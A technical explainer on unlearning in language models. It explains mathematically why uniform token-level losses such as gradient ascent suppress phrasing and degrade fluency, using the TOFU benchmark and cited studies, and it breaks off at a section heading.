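# Why uniform token-level unlearning losses such as gradient ascent damage the fluency of language models

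## How a language model is made to forget, token by token

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For a large language model, the data might be somebody's medical details, a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a weapon. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have personal data deleted, and the direct way to honour such a request is to retrain the model without the data. Retraining a large model for each request costs far too much, so researchers alter the finished model instead.

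The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting a model to predict a text worse. A few steps can be enough to stop the model from reciting a passage. With more steps, or more text to remove, the model often begins to produce repetitive or meaningless sentences, and the damage can extend well beyond the deleted material. Two suspected causes are that the method lowers the probability of every word in an unwanted answer alike, including articles and stock phrases, and that it keeps lowering those probabilities for as long as training continues.

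### One answer and its parts

Much of the research on this problem uses a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) presented in *TOFU*, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. It consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, one of whom is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One question gives a place and date of birth (Kuwait City, 08/09/1956) and asks for the author's full name. The stored answer reads down the left-hand column:

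| Part of the answer | What it carries |
|---|---|
| The full name of the fictitious author | Stock phrasing |
| born in Kuwait City, Kuwait | A repetition of the question |
| on the 8th of September, 1956 | A repetition of the question, with the date spelled out |
| is | Grammar |
| Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. | The fact to remove |

The secret takes up three of the 22 words. Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and an unusual name such as Al-Kuwaiti usually takes several. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) calls the tokens that carry the targeted information forget-specific. These are typically names, dates and quantities. The other tokens are structural, and the model would often produce them even if it had never seen the targeted data. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025)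 makes the same distinction between "unwanted" and "general" words, and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes it between sensitive and common tokens.

The phrasing is common in other TOFU answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reprints one that names Kalkidan Abera, born in Addis Ababa, and it follows the same sentence pattern almost word for word, omitting only "fictitious".

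The same examples also show that the line between structural and factual tokens is sometimes unclear. Dates in two of the other questions put the month first (06/30/1975, 05/25/1930), so a model that had never seen the answer about Al-Kuwaiti could well read 08/09 as the ninth of August. "8th of September" therefore carries a small fact of its own. Another question asks what motivates Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti to keep writing in the French literature genre, and its answer opens by repeating his name, which any competent model could copy from the question. Whether a token is structural depends on what the model has already read at that point, so the same name can be structural in one answer and not in another.

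### From scores to a loss

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary,

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp(z_j)}.$$

Suppose only three tokens can follow "1956 is", with invented logits of 5 for "Basil", 2 for "Leila" and 1 for "unknown". Softmax gives them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities must add up to one, so making "Basil" less likely makes at least one other token more likely.

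The training loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is small when the model was nearly sure of that token (0.07 for "Basil" above) and grows as the probability shrinks (3.07 if the correct token had been "Leila"). For a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$, the losses at the single positions add up:

$$\ell(q,a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

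Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a_{<i}$ denotes the answer tokens before position $i$. The model receives the question as context, but the sum has no term for the question's tokens, so training does not directly make the model more or less likely to generate them. The preceding answer tokens come from the stored answer, even where the model would have written something else. The prediction of "Basil" is therefore conditioned on the question and the whole stock sentence before that word.

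Some methods use this sum as it stands, while others, including that of Maini and colleagues, divide it by the length of the answer. The choice changes how much a token counts relative to tokens in other answers. TOFU's answer about an author named Hina Ameen has six words, "The author's name is Hina Ameen." Under the sum, each of these words counts as much as each word of the 22-word answer about Al-Kuwaiti, but under the average it counts almost four times as much. Tokens within a single answer count equally either way. Multiplying the loss by a constant has little effect in most of these experiments, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales its own steps.

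### Turning the loss around

An unlearning experiment divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares the altered model with one retrained on the retain set alone. The more closely their behaviour matches, the more successful the unlearning. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) splits the aim into two conflicting goals, removing the targeted knowledge and retaining the rest.

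Gradient ascent keeps the loss of ordinary training and reverses its sign. Written as something to minimise, over a forget set $D_f$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \sum_{(q,a)\in D_f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

Training lowered the loss on these answers, so gradient ascent raises it again to try to undo what the model learned from them. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent sends the model along a new path rather than back along the path of its original training, and leaves much of the underlying representation in place. They also find that none of the methods they review produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

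The mismatch arises partly because minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}$ pushes the probability of every token in the answer towards zero. A retrained model would also give "Basil" a lower probability, but that probability would settle at some modest value, whereas the loss has no minimum. The retrained model would still give a high probability to structural tokens such as "the author born in", because its training data includes that phrasing in answers about other people. On these tokens, gradient ascent moves the model away from the retrained model, which is the standard for successful unlearning.

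GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds a counterweight. It combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} - \lambda\sum_{(q,a)\in D_r}\ \sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. Maini and colleagues average each loss and weight the two equally. They draw one random retain example for every forget example, so that the computation stays in proportion to the amount of text to remove. A similar method replaces the retain loss with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on retain text have drifted from the original model's.

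The word "uniform" refers to the weights inside the forget loss. Yüce and colleagues write a general version in which each answer token has its own weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} w_i \log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

A uniform loss sets every $w_i$ to 1, or to $1/|a|$ if it is averaged over the length of the answer. Methods that select tokens would ideally give weight 1 to "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" and 0 to the other words. Equal weights do not produce equal gradients, however, because each token's gradient also depends on its current probability. At the start of training, a comma that the model predicts with near certainty gets a much smaller gradient than a name to which the model assigns a lower probability.

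Uniformity is also different from saturation. A forget loss saturates if its push on a token fades as that token becomes improbable. Gradient ascent is uniform and does not saturate, but a uniform loss can saturate, so experiments can in principle separate their effects.

### Early experiments

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied the reversed loss to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Their targets were 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters had memorised from their training data. They summed the loss over every token of a passage. The larger models lost little or nothing on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, and some scores rose. In the best cases, accuracy on Lambada, a test of linguistic reasoning, rose by eight to ten percentage points.

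Two features of the set-up probably kept the damage small. Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it less well than an average passage it had never seen, a threshold it could reach in a few updates. They also removed only a few passages at a time. Removing many at once substantially lowered general performance, and they recommended removing them in smaller, successive batches. Nine of the thirteen tests were also classification tasks, which are a poor measure of whether a model can still write.

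In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. They reported that the reversed loss did not give promising results. To explain why, they gave the example of a passage from the forget set in which Harry says "Hello. My name is Harry". They argued that penalising the model for predicting the final "Harry" would make it unlearn the meaning of "my name is" rather than the novels.

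The penalised token in the example is the name, though people often take the example as a warning about function words. The name is easy to predict because the speaker is named a few words earlier. Anyone who understands an introduction can supply it without having read the books, just as a model can repeat Al-Kuwaiti's name from a question that contains it. Eldan and Russinovich add that predicting most tokens in the novels likewise takes a command of language and no knowledge of the story. Their second objection concerns tokens that do carry the story. A model asked for Harry Potter's two best friends is almost certain to begin with "Ron" or "Hermione". Since the gradient is small at high probabilities, pushing "Ron" out of first place would take a very large number of steps, and "Hermione" would then become the most likely token.

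### What TOFU measured

TOFU made it possible to test these worries in a controlled setting. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictional authors, 4,000 in all, from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. A model can learn about these authors only from the pairs, so researchers can produce the retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

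Maini and colleagues score a method on two axes, and both rely on a quantity they call the truth ratio. For each question they take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $A$ of five wrong answers built on the same template. If the paraphrase says that an author's primary genre is historical fiction, a wrong answer says that it is romance. The truth ratio compares their probabilities. To adjust for length, let $g(a)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an answer $a$. Then

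$$R = \frac{\tfrac15\sum_{a\in A} g(a)}{g(\tilde a)}.$$

A low truth ratio means that the model still favours the correct answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set could come from the same distribution. A p-value above the customary 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios.

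Model utility measures how well the model keeps what it should not forget. It combines three measures (the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio) on three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single value near zero pulls the whole score down. It excludes questions from the forget set, so a model could write nonsense about the forgotten authors without lowering its model utility, as long as it still wrote well about everything else.

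Forget quality does not detect such nonsense either. The right and wrong answers share a template, so damage to the template lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the truth ratio. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may give similarly low probabilities to true and false answers and so match the retrained model's truth ratios. Forget quality can also improve while the model still gives correct answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports a run of gradient ascent on the 1% split in which forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 (closer to 0 is better), yet the model still answered correctly that Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

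Maini and colleagues used these scores to test gradient ascent, GradDiff, the variant with a KL term, and a method that trains the model to say it does not know. When they tried to remove two authors from Llama-2-7B, model utility barely changed, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. When they tried to remove more authors, every method lost a great deal of utility. The models began to write gibberish on all four sets of questions, including the one on world facts, after as few as two passes through the forget set. This happened even when the method had access to retain data, although methods that used retain data outperformed those that did not.

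Such damage is generally called over-forgetting. Zhang and colleagues use the term "catastrophic collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model's utility falls towards zero and its output turns to gibberish.

*SEPS* (2025) includes an example question about how the author Al-Kuwaiti's life and writing were influenced by the parents' vocations. In the stored answer, the father's work as a florist inspired a love of nature and fine detail. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the model's answer began "KuwKing's unique Kitchen unique Kuwaiti unique unique Kitchen" and kept repeating the same few words. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) shows a similarly garbled reply from PDU, a newer method that flattens the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

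A retrained model would do neither of these things. On the 1% split, it would have been trained on 3,960 other question-answer pairs in the same style, and it would answer a question about Al-Kuwaiti with an ordinary sentence whose details were wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe this target behaviour as similar templates with incorrect entities. *SAUL* (2026) prints replies from three newer unlearning methods to the question about the author born in Kuwait City. None contains the right name. Two are well-formed sentences that give the name as Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary and Leila Al-Sabah respectively, but the third says that the author's full name is "Basma experience experience experience".

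## What gradient ascent does to the probability of one token

Gradient ascent lowers an unwanted token's probability by changing the logits. At a single position, the change follows from the softmax formula. The formula shows why the method is slow to lower the probability of a token that the model predicts with near certainty, why it keeps pushing long after the token has become improbable, and which other tokens gain the lost probability.

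### The update on the logits

Call the token in the stored answer the target, and write $t$ for it and $p$ for its current probability. At this position, gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which softmax expands to

$$\log p = z_t - \log\sum_{j}\exp(z_j).$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_t} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq t).$$

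A training step of size $\eta$ moves each logit against its derivative:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta(1-p), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j.$$

A gradient ascent step lowers the target's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the target's probability, and raises every other logit in proportion to its own token's probability. The other probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the rises together equal the fall. If the target "Basil" has a probability of 93.6%, "Leila" 4.7% and "unknown" 1.7%, a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Basil" by 0.064 and raises the logits of "Leila" and "unknown" by 0.047 and 0.017.

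The push on the target, $1-p$, is only 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 99%. It grows as the token becomes less likely, reaching 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.99 at 1%, and approaches its maximum of 1 as the probability approaches zero.

Ordinary training uses the same quantities with the signs reversed, so it raises the target's logit by $\eta(1-p)$. This step shrinks as the token's probability rises. Once the probability reaches 99.99%, each step moves the logit by only a ten-thousandth of $\eta$, and training on that token practically stops. Gradient ascent lowers the logit by the same formula, so its steps are smallest at the start, when $p$ is near 1, and grow as $p$ falls.

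### A toy calculation with two tokens

The simplest case has a vocabulary of two tokens, the target and one alternative. In each step the target's logit falls by $\eta(1-p)$ and the alternative's rises by the same amount. The difference between the two logits, $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore falls by $2\eta(1-p)$. Let $s$ stand for training time, meaning the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If the steps are small,

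$$\frac{dm}{ds} = -2(1-p) = -\frac{2}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\left(m + e^{m}\right) = -2.$$

The quantity $m + e^m$ falls at a constant rate of 2. At even odds $m$ is 0 and $m + e^m$ is 1, so a token that starts at $m_0$ reaches a probability of 50% after a time of $(m_0 + e^{m_0} - 1)/2$:

| Starting probability | Time to fall to 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 |
| 95.7% | 12 |
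| 99% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 502 |

Under gradient ascent, a token that starts at 99% probability takes more than a hundred times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 60%. Eldan and Russinovich raised this difficulty about the name "Ron".

The probability falls quickly once it is below 50%. It takes 51 units of time to fall from 99% to 50%, but only 2.8 more to reach 1%. After that, it falls by another factor of 100 every 2.3 units, and this continues indefinitely.

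In this toy model, gradient ascent exactly reverses ordinary training. Training raises $m + e^m$ at the same constant rate at which ascent lowers it, so raising a token's probability from 50% to 99% takes 51 units, as does lowering it back. But ascent does not stop where training began. If the model gave the token a probability of 10% before training on the forget set, ascent still pushes at nine-tenths of its maximum strength when the probability returns to 10%, and the probability keeps falling.

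The times in the table apply to plain gradient descent with fixed steps. AdamW scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a batch of only near-certain tokens would shift faster than the table shows. The comparison between tokens in the same batch is more robust, because dividing their pushes by a common factor doesn't change the ratio between them. A target token with probability 60% contributes a push of 0.40 and one with probability 99% contributes 0.01, so the ratio stays at 40 to 1.

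### A loss with no floor

Because the push approaches 1 rather than 0, nothing in the forget loss stops the process. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a loss as saturating if its push on a target's logit stays below some bound that depends only on the token's probability and shrinks to zero with it. Gradient ascent fails this test because its push grows as the probability shrinks.

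Zhang and colleagues made this the standard explanation of catastrophic collapse in 2024. They began with a linear classifier, which computes scores by multiplying an input $x$ by a matrix of weights. For an example that the classifier has unlearned, the gradient on the weights of the old label is approximately $x$. The gradient does not shrink as the classifier unlearns the example further, so each step can move the output by a constant amount.

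They then proved a version of the argument for two-class logistic regression, assuming that the forget set has no more examples than the model has weights and that the examples are nearly orthogonal. The distance between the current and original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under negative preference optimization (NPO), the saturating loss they proposed instead. The two-token calculation gives the same two rates. Once the target is improbable, ascent lowers $m$ by 2 per unit of time, whereas ordinary training on an already likely token raises $m$ only logarithmically.

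Zhang and colleagues also tested gradient ascent on artificial data, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, each with a single yes-or-no label. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the model's predictions on the forget set very close to the retrained model's. On the retain set, its predictions kept moving further from the retrained model's, even when the researchers added a retain loss and chose the learning rate to keep training stable. Because this task has no sentences, and therefore no structural tokens, treating tokens unequally could not have prevented the divergence.

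Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU are consistent with gradient ascent overshooting its target. On the 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply, with or without a retain loss. On the larger splits, it rose without reaching the 0.05 threshold, then dropped to a tiny fraction of its peak. Stopping early would help, but the researchers found that the best time to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

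More recently, Yin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a Llama model with one billion parameters, and its loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12 per token. If the reported loss is an average over tokens, as is usual, the model was giving the correct tokens of the retain set far lower probabilities than uniform guessing would. This was a single run, with one example per step, on a model that another unlearning method had already altered, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a fresh model would fail.

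Divergence damages the model because the network uses the same weights to predict many other tokens, and those weights keep changing. In the two-token example, driving $m$ towards minus infinity does no harm alone, because a token is practically absent from the output whether its probability is one in a million or one in a trillion.

### The inverse-probability factor

Another account of the problem starts from the chain rule, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ as

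$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The factor $1/p$ grows without limit as the token becomes improbable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, attribute the degenerate text that gradient ascent produces to this factor, citing earlier work on a weighted version of the method. Read on its own, the factor suggests that the updates explode. They do not, because $\nabla_\theta\, p$ shrinks at the same time. The slope of $p$ with respect to the target's own logit is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying it by $1/p$ gives back the push derived above:

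| Probability $p$ | Factor $1/p$ | Slope of $p$, $p(1-p)$ | Push on the logit, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The third column shows the effect of minimising the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The push would be strongest at a probability of 0.5 and would fade towards 0 and 1, so the loss would saturate. Taking the logarithm introduces the factor $1/p$, which cancels the fading near 0 and so leaves the loss without a floor. Weighted gradient ascent counteracts this factor by multiplying each token's loss by a power of $p$.

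### Where the lost probability goes

Since each alternative's logit rises by $\eta\,p_j$, the alternatives that were already likely rise fastest. Continuing the example of "Basil", "Leila" and "unknown" with small steps shows how far this goes:

| "Basil" | "Leila" | "unknown" | Ratio of "Leila" to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 43.9% | 6.1% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 85.6% | 4.4% | 19 |
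| 1% | 97.4% | 1.6% | 62 |

"Leila" ends up with nearly everything. "Unknown" gains at first and then falls back below its starting point, although training never targeted it. The reason is visible in the change to an alternative's log-probability over one small step:

$$\Delta\log p_j \approx \eta\left[\,p_j + p(1-p) - \sum_{k\neq t}p_k^2\,\right].$$

While the target is still fairly likely, the middle term is large and most alternatives gain probability. As $p$ approaches zero, the middle term vanishes, and an alternative gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all the alternatives. When one alternative dominates, only that one meets this condition, so its probability rises while the others' probabilities fall.

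Li and colleagues call the movement of probability towards already likely alternatives the squeezing effect, a term from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's research on fine-tuning language models. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes the effect as a counterintuitive result of applying gradient ascent improperly.

The effect matters for unlearning because the most likely alternative is often a different wording of the same fact. Zhai and colleagues make this argument in an appendix. They assume that the update affects all non-target tokens uniformly, and derive that gradient ascent leaves the ratios between those tokens unchanged. Each alternative therefore gains probability in proportion to what it already had, and a synonym in second place would take over from the suppressed word.

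The exact gradient does not satisfy that assumption. Over one step, it multiplies the ratio between two non-target tokens $i$ and $j$ by

$$\exp\bigl(\eta\,(p_i - p_j)\bigr).$$

The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities stays fixed only if they are equally likely. In the example, a fixed ratio would give "Leila" 72% and "unknown" 27% when "Basil" had fallen to 1%. The exact update gives them 97% and 1.6%.

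The accuracy of the approximation depends on how the alternatives divide the remaining probability. If no alternative holds more than 1% of that remainder, lowering the target's probability from 99% to 1% changes the ratio between any two alternatives by about 10% at most, and the claim of Zhai and colleagues nearly holds. The claim fails badly when one alternative is much more likely than the others. The correction strengthens their conclusion about synonyms, because a leading synonym gains more than its proportional share.

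The example also supports their point that suppressing a token doesn't always leave the model uncertain. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, starts at 0.27 and rises to 0.88 when "Basil" falls to 50%. By the time "Basil" reaches 1%, entropy has dropped to 0.14, so the model is more confident than it was at the start.

### From free logits to shared weights

In a real model, the logits do not move independently, as we have assumed so far, because they come from shared weights. The network turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and has an output vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The logit of token $v$ is the dot product $w_v\cdot h$.

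A step that changes only the output vectors reproduces the rule for free logits, multiplied by the squared length of $h$. Training also changes the layers that produce $h$, however. If those layers could move $h$ freely, a step would take it in the direction

$$-\,(w_t - \bar w), \qquad \bar w = \sum_v p_v w_v,$$

and the logit of any token $v$ would change by $-\eta\, w_v\cdot(w_t - \bar w)$. The token's own probability has almost no influence on this expression. A rare token can gain if its output vector points away from the target's, and a likely synonym can fall along with the target if the two vectors are similar. Shared weights can thus work against the squeezing effect or send probability to tokens that had almost none.

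In the thesis, Ren separates these influences by splitting the effect of one training example on the prediction for another example into three factors. The prediction gap is the push on the logits at the training example. The similarity term measures how strongly the network transfers that push to the other example, and the normalisation term accounts for the constraint that probabilities add up to one.

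Li and colleagues use the decomposition to analyse unlearning. They print the prediction gap for gradient ascent as the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted at the target token, but this is the gap for ordinary training. The loss they minimise gives the opposite sign, and their later comparison between gradient ascent and their own method is correct with that sign.

### What happens in trained models

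Li and colleagues looked for the squeezing effect in models unlearned on TOFU's 10% split. They sampled answers from the original model and sorted them into three bands by the probability the model assigned them. When scored by a language model, the answers in the most probable band were closest in meaning to the stored answers. They then tracked the probability of each band during unlearning.

Under gradient ascent, the most probable answers at first became more probable, as the squeezing effect predicts, but later their probability collapsed. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient ascent's overly aggressive updates. Under NPO, the increase lasted, and the model tended to paraphrase what it was meant to forget. For example, one stored answer was that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience, and after NPO the model answered, "She mainly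 writes in English."

The one-position rule cannot explain the later collapse, because under that rule the leading alternative keeps gaining probability. The collapse suggests that the shared weights are responsible, although the experiment does not isolate their effect. The bands also consist of whole answers, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a drop could reflect damage to a few grammatical words as easily as loss of the fact.

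*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a set of privacy questions that GPT-4 generated. It describes a "probability seesaw", in which lowering the target token's probability raises the probabilities of other tokens, and finds that the outcome depends on the shape of the original distribution.

Xu and colleagues describe two steps in Llama-2-7B, whose distribution had several peaks. Suppressing the top token first promotes another likely token, which may be just as sensitive. Further training then suppresses the other likely tokens too and scatters probability over random ones. Gemma-2-2B's distribution had a single peak, which unlearning flattened, spreading the probability more evenly over random tokens.

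The formulas account for much of this. When a distribution has a strong runner-up, the runner-up ends up with nearly all the probability, which matches the first step in Llama-2. When there is a single peak and no strong alternative, the remaining tokens keep roughly their old ratios, so removing the peak scales up all their probabilities. Gradient ascent at one position is again not enough to explain the second step in Llama-2. The runner-up in one answer may be the target in another, so that training on the whole forget set suppresses both.

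The evidence for the order of the two steps is indirect. Xu and colleagues illustrate the first step with a model unlearned by NPO and the second with one unlearned by gradient ascent, rather than following one model over time. Li and colleagues did follow a model through training, and they found the same order, a rise followed by a collapse. Xu and colleagues also combined gradient ascent with a retain loss and with SURE, a technique that updates only the parameters most relevant to forgetting, so their results may differ from those of plain gradient ascent.

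*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) measured the entropy of the first answer token on multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. Models unlearned with methods from the gradient-ascent family, which includes GradDiff and NPO, had extremely low entropy. A few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, had logits far above the rest, so the distribution was sharply peaked rather than flat.

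The distortion was strong enough to look like an admission of ignorance. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, which stated that the model did not know. Models from this family chose it very often, but they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, an NPO model picked the admission of ignorance 19% of the time and the remark about the weather 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Training had shifted probability away from the letters A to D, and much of it had moved to E regardless of the text of that option.

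A rare token with a very high score is hard to explain with free logits, because an alternative with almost no probability gets almost no upward push. Movement of the hidden vector could produce it, because this changes each token's score according to the direction of its output vector. The results of Gu and colleagues and those of Xu and colleagues do not necessarily conflict, as they come from different models, forget sets and positions in the answer. Together they show that suppressing a target token does not determine how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens.

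Sampling from a nearly flat distribution would produce words with little connection to one another. If the distribution instead has a sharp peak on an irrelevant token, the model would write that token and repeat it for as long as the peak persists. When Li and colleagues asked a model unlearned by gradient ascent about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, it answered by repeating the word "always".

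## Why words of grammar and phrasing are suppressed along with the facts

Unlearned models often lose the phrasing of a memorised answer before they lose the name in it. Some can no longer produce the stock sentence but still supply the right name when the prompt provides the rest of the sentence. The size of the gradients would suggest the opposite order, because gradient ascent produces only a small gradient on a token that the model predicts with near certainty. Articles and commas inside a memorised answer are often that predictable, while names tend to be less so.

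Considering one token position at a time underestimates the effect on phrasing. A forget set repeats its phrasing across many answers, and the model predicts that phrasing with the same weights each time, so the small updates against it add up. A name that the model has to recall in only one answer gets no comparable updates from the others.

### How small pushes add up

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Sangyeon Yoon, Hyesoo Hong and colleagues print nine TOFU answers that give an author's full name. All nine begin with "The", and eight continue with "full name" or "author", but the names all differ.

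Take two of these answers, A and B, and write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the hidden vectors from which the model predicts "The". If "The" has probability $p_B$ in answer B, a gradient ascent step on B shifts the output vector of "The" by $-\eta(1-p_B)h_B$. The prediction in answer A uses the same output vector, so the step on B also changes the logit of "The" there:

$$\Delta z_{\text{The}}^{A} = -\eta\,(1-p_B)\,h_A\cdot h_B.$$

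The step lowers "The" in A exactly as much as in B if the two hidden vectors are identical, and leaves A unaffected if they are perpendicular. Both questions open with "What is the full name of", so the vectors are probably similar.

Names are affected differently. A step that suppresses "Hina" in answer B hardly changes the probability of "Basil", which is already almost zero at that position, and any change is an increase. In TOFU's other answers about Al-Kuwaiti, the model can usually copy the name from the question, and its hidden vector when copying is likely to differ from the one it uses to recall the name.

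A model learns to write "The" from an enormous amount of text, but that training does not directly protect the word from being suppressed. The size of each unlearning step depends on the model's current probabilities and hidden vectors, regardless of how many examples produced them.

The two-token calculation can include this effect. Suppose that several answers share a structural token with a probability of 99%, that their hidden vectors are identical and have length 1, and that training goes through all the answers equally often. With $n$ such answers, the token falls $n$ times as fast:

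| Answers that share the token | Time to fall from 99% to 50% | Starting probability of a unique name that takes equally long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 99% |
| 2 | 26 | 98% |
| 5 | 10.3 | 95% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 82% |

A unique name that starts at 95.7% probability takes 12.2 units of time to fall to 50%. A structural token that starts at 99% gets less than a quarter of the name's push from any single answer, but if five answers share the token, it falls to 50% sooner, after 10.3 units.

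Real hidden vectors are never identical. If each pair has a cosine similarity of $c$, a structural token shared by $n$ answers falls $1+(n-1)c$ times as fast as it would alone. With five answers, $c$ must exceed 0.80 for the structural token to fall before the name. With twenty, 0.17 is enough. Repetition across a large forget set can therefore outweigh considerable differences in context.

The order of events also matters. The table below compares the two tokens over time, with five answers and identical hidden vectors. The last column is the loss on the structural token divided by the loss on the name.

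| Time | Structural token | Name | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95.7% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 98% | 93% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 72% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 12 | below 0.001% | 54% | 27 |

For most of the run, very little seems to happen. Then the probability of the structural token collapses while the name is still more likely than not. If training continues, the name's probability collapses too, and the ratio drifts back towards 5, the number of answers that share the token.

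### Phrasing and names in TOFU

Yoon and colleagues measured this ratio in trained models. They started from a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all of TOFU and tried to remove its knowledge of ten of the authors. They used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between moving the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close to the original's on the retain set. They mainly analyzed the roughly ten questions that ask for a forgotten author's full name.

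For questions answered with a name, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into the name and the template around it, then divided the average loss on the template by the average loss on the name. This ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so they conclude that the updates disproportionately affected the phrasing. They attribute this to the rigid patterns of both questions and answers, which reinforce each other.

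The rise fits the toy calculation, but a ratio of averages is a rough measure. The template covers more than grammar, because it includes the birthplace and date that the answer copies from the question. The average for a name also includes pieces that are easy to predict, such as "Al-Kuwaiti" after "Basil Mahfouz", which could keep the name's average loss low even if the model had become unsure of the first word.

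A simpler test avoids both problems. Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of the stored answer, through "is", and let it continue. They counted only the exact full name as a success. The model produced it in about 90% of cases throughout unlearning, even at stages when it rarely gave the name in reply to the question alone.

The supplied opening is the same context in which the forget loss had lowered the name's probability. In most answers, then, the name was still the model's top prediction after unlearning, at the position where training had targeted it. Unlearning had removed the phrasing but not the fact. Since the test changes only the prompt, the name must have come from the unlearned model's own weights.

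Yoon and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that unlearning mainly suppresses templates. It is strong evidence that the name remained available, but it doesn't show that the template was suppressed because it was repeated, since the researchers did not vary how many answers shared a phrase while holding everything else constant.

### Restoring the phrasing restores the name

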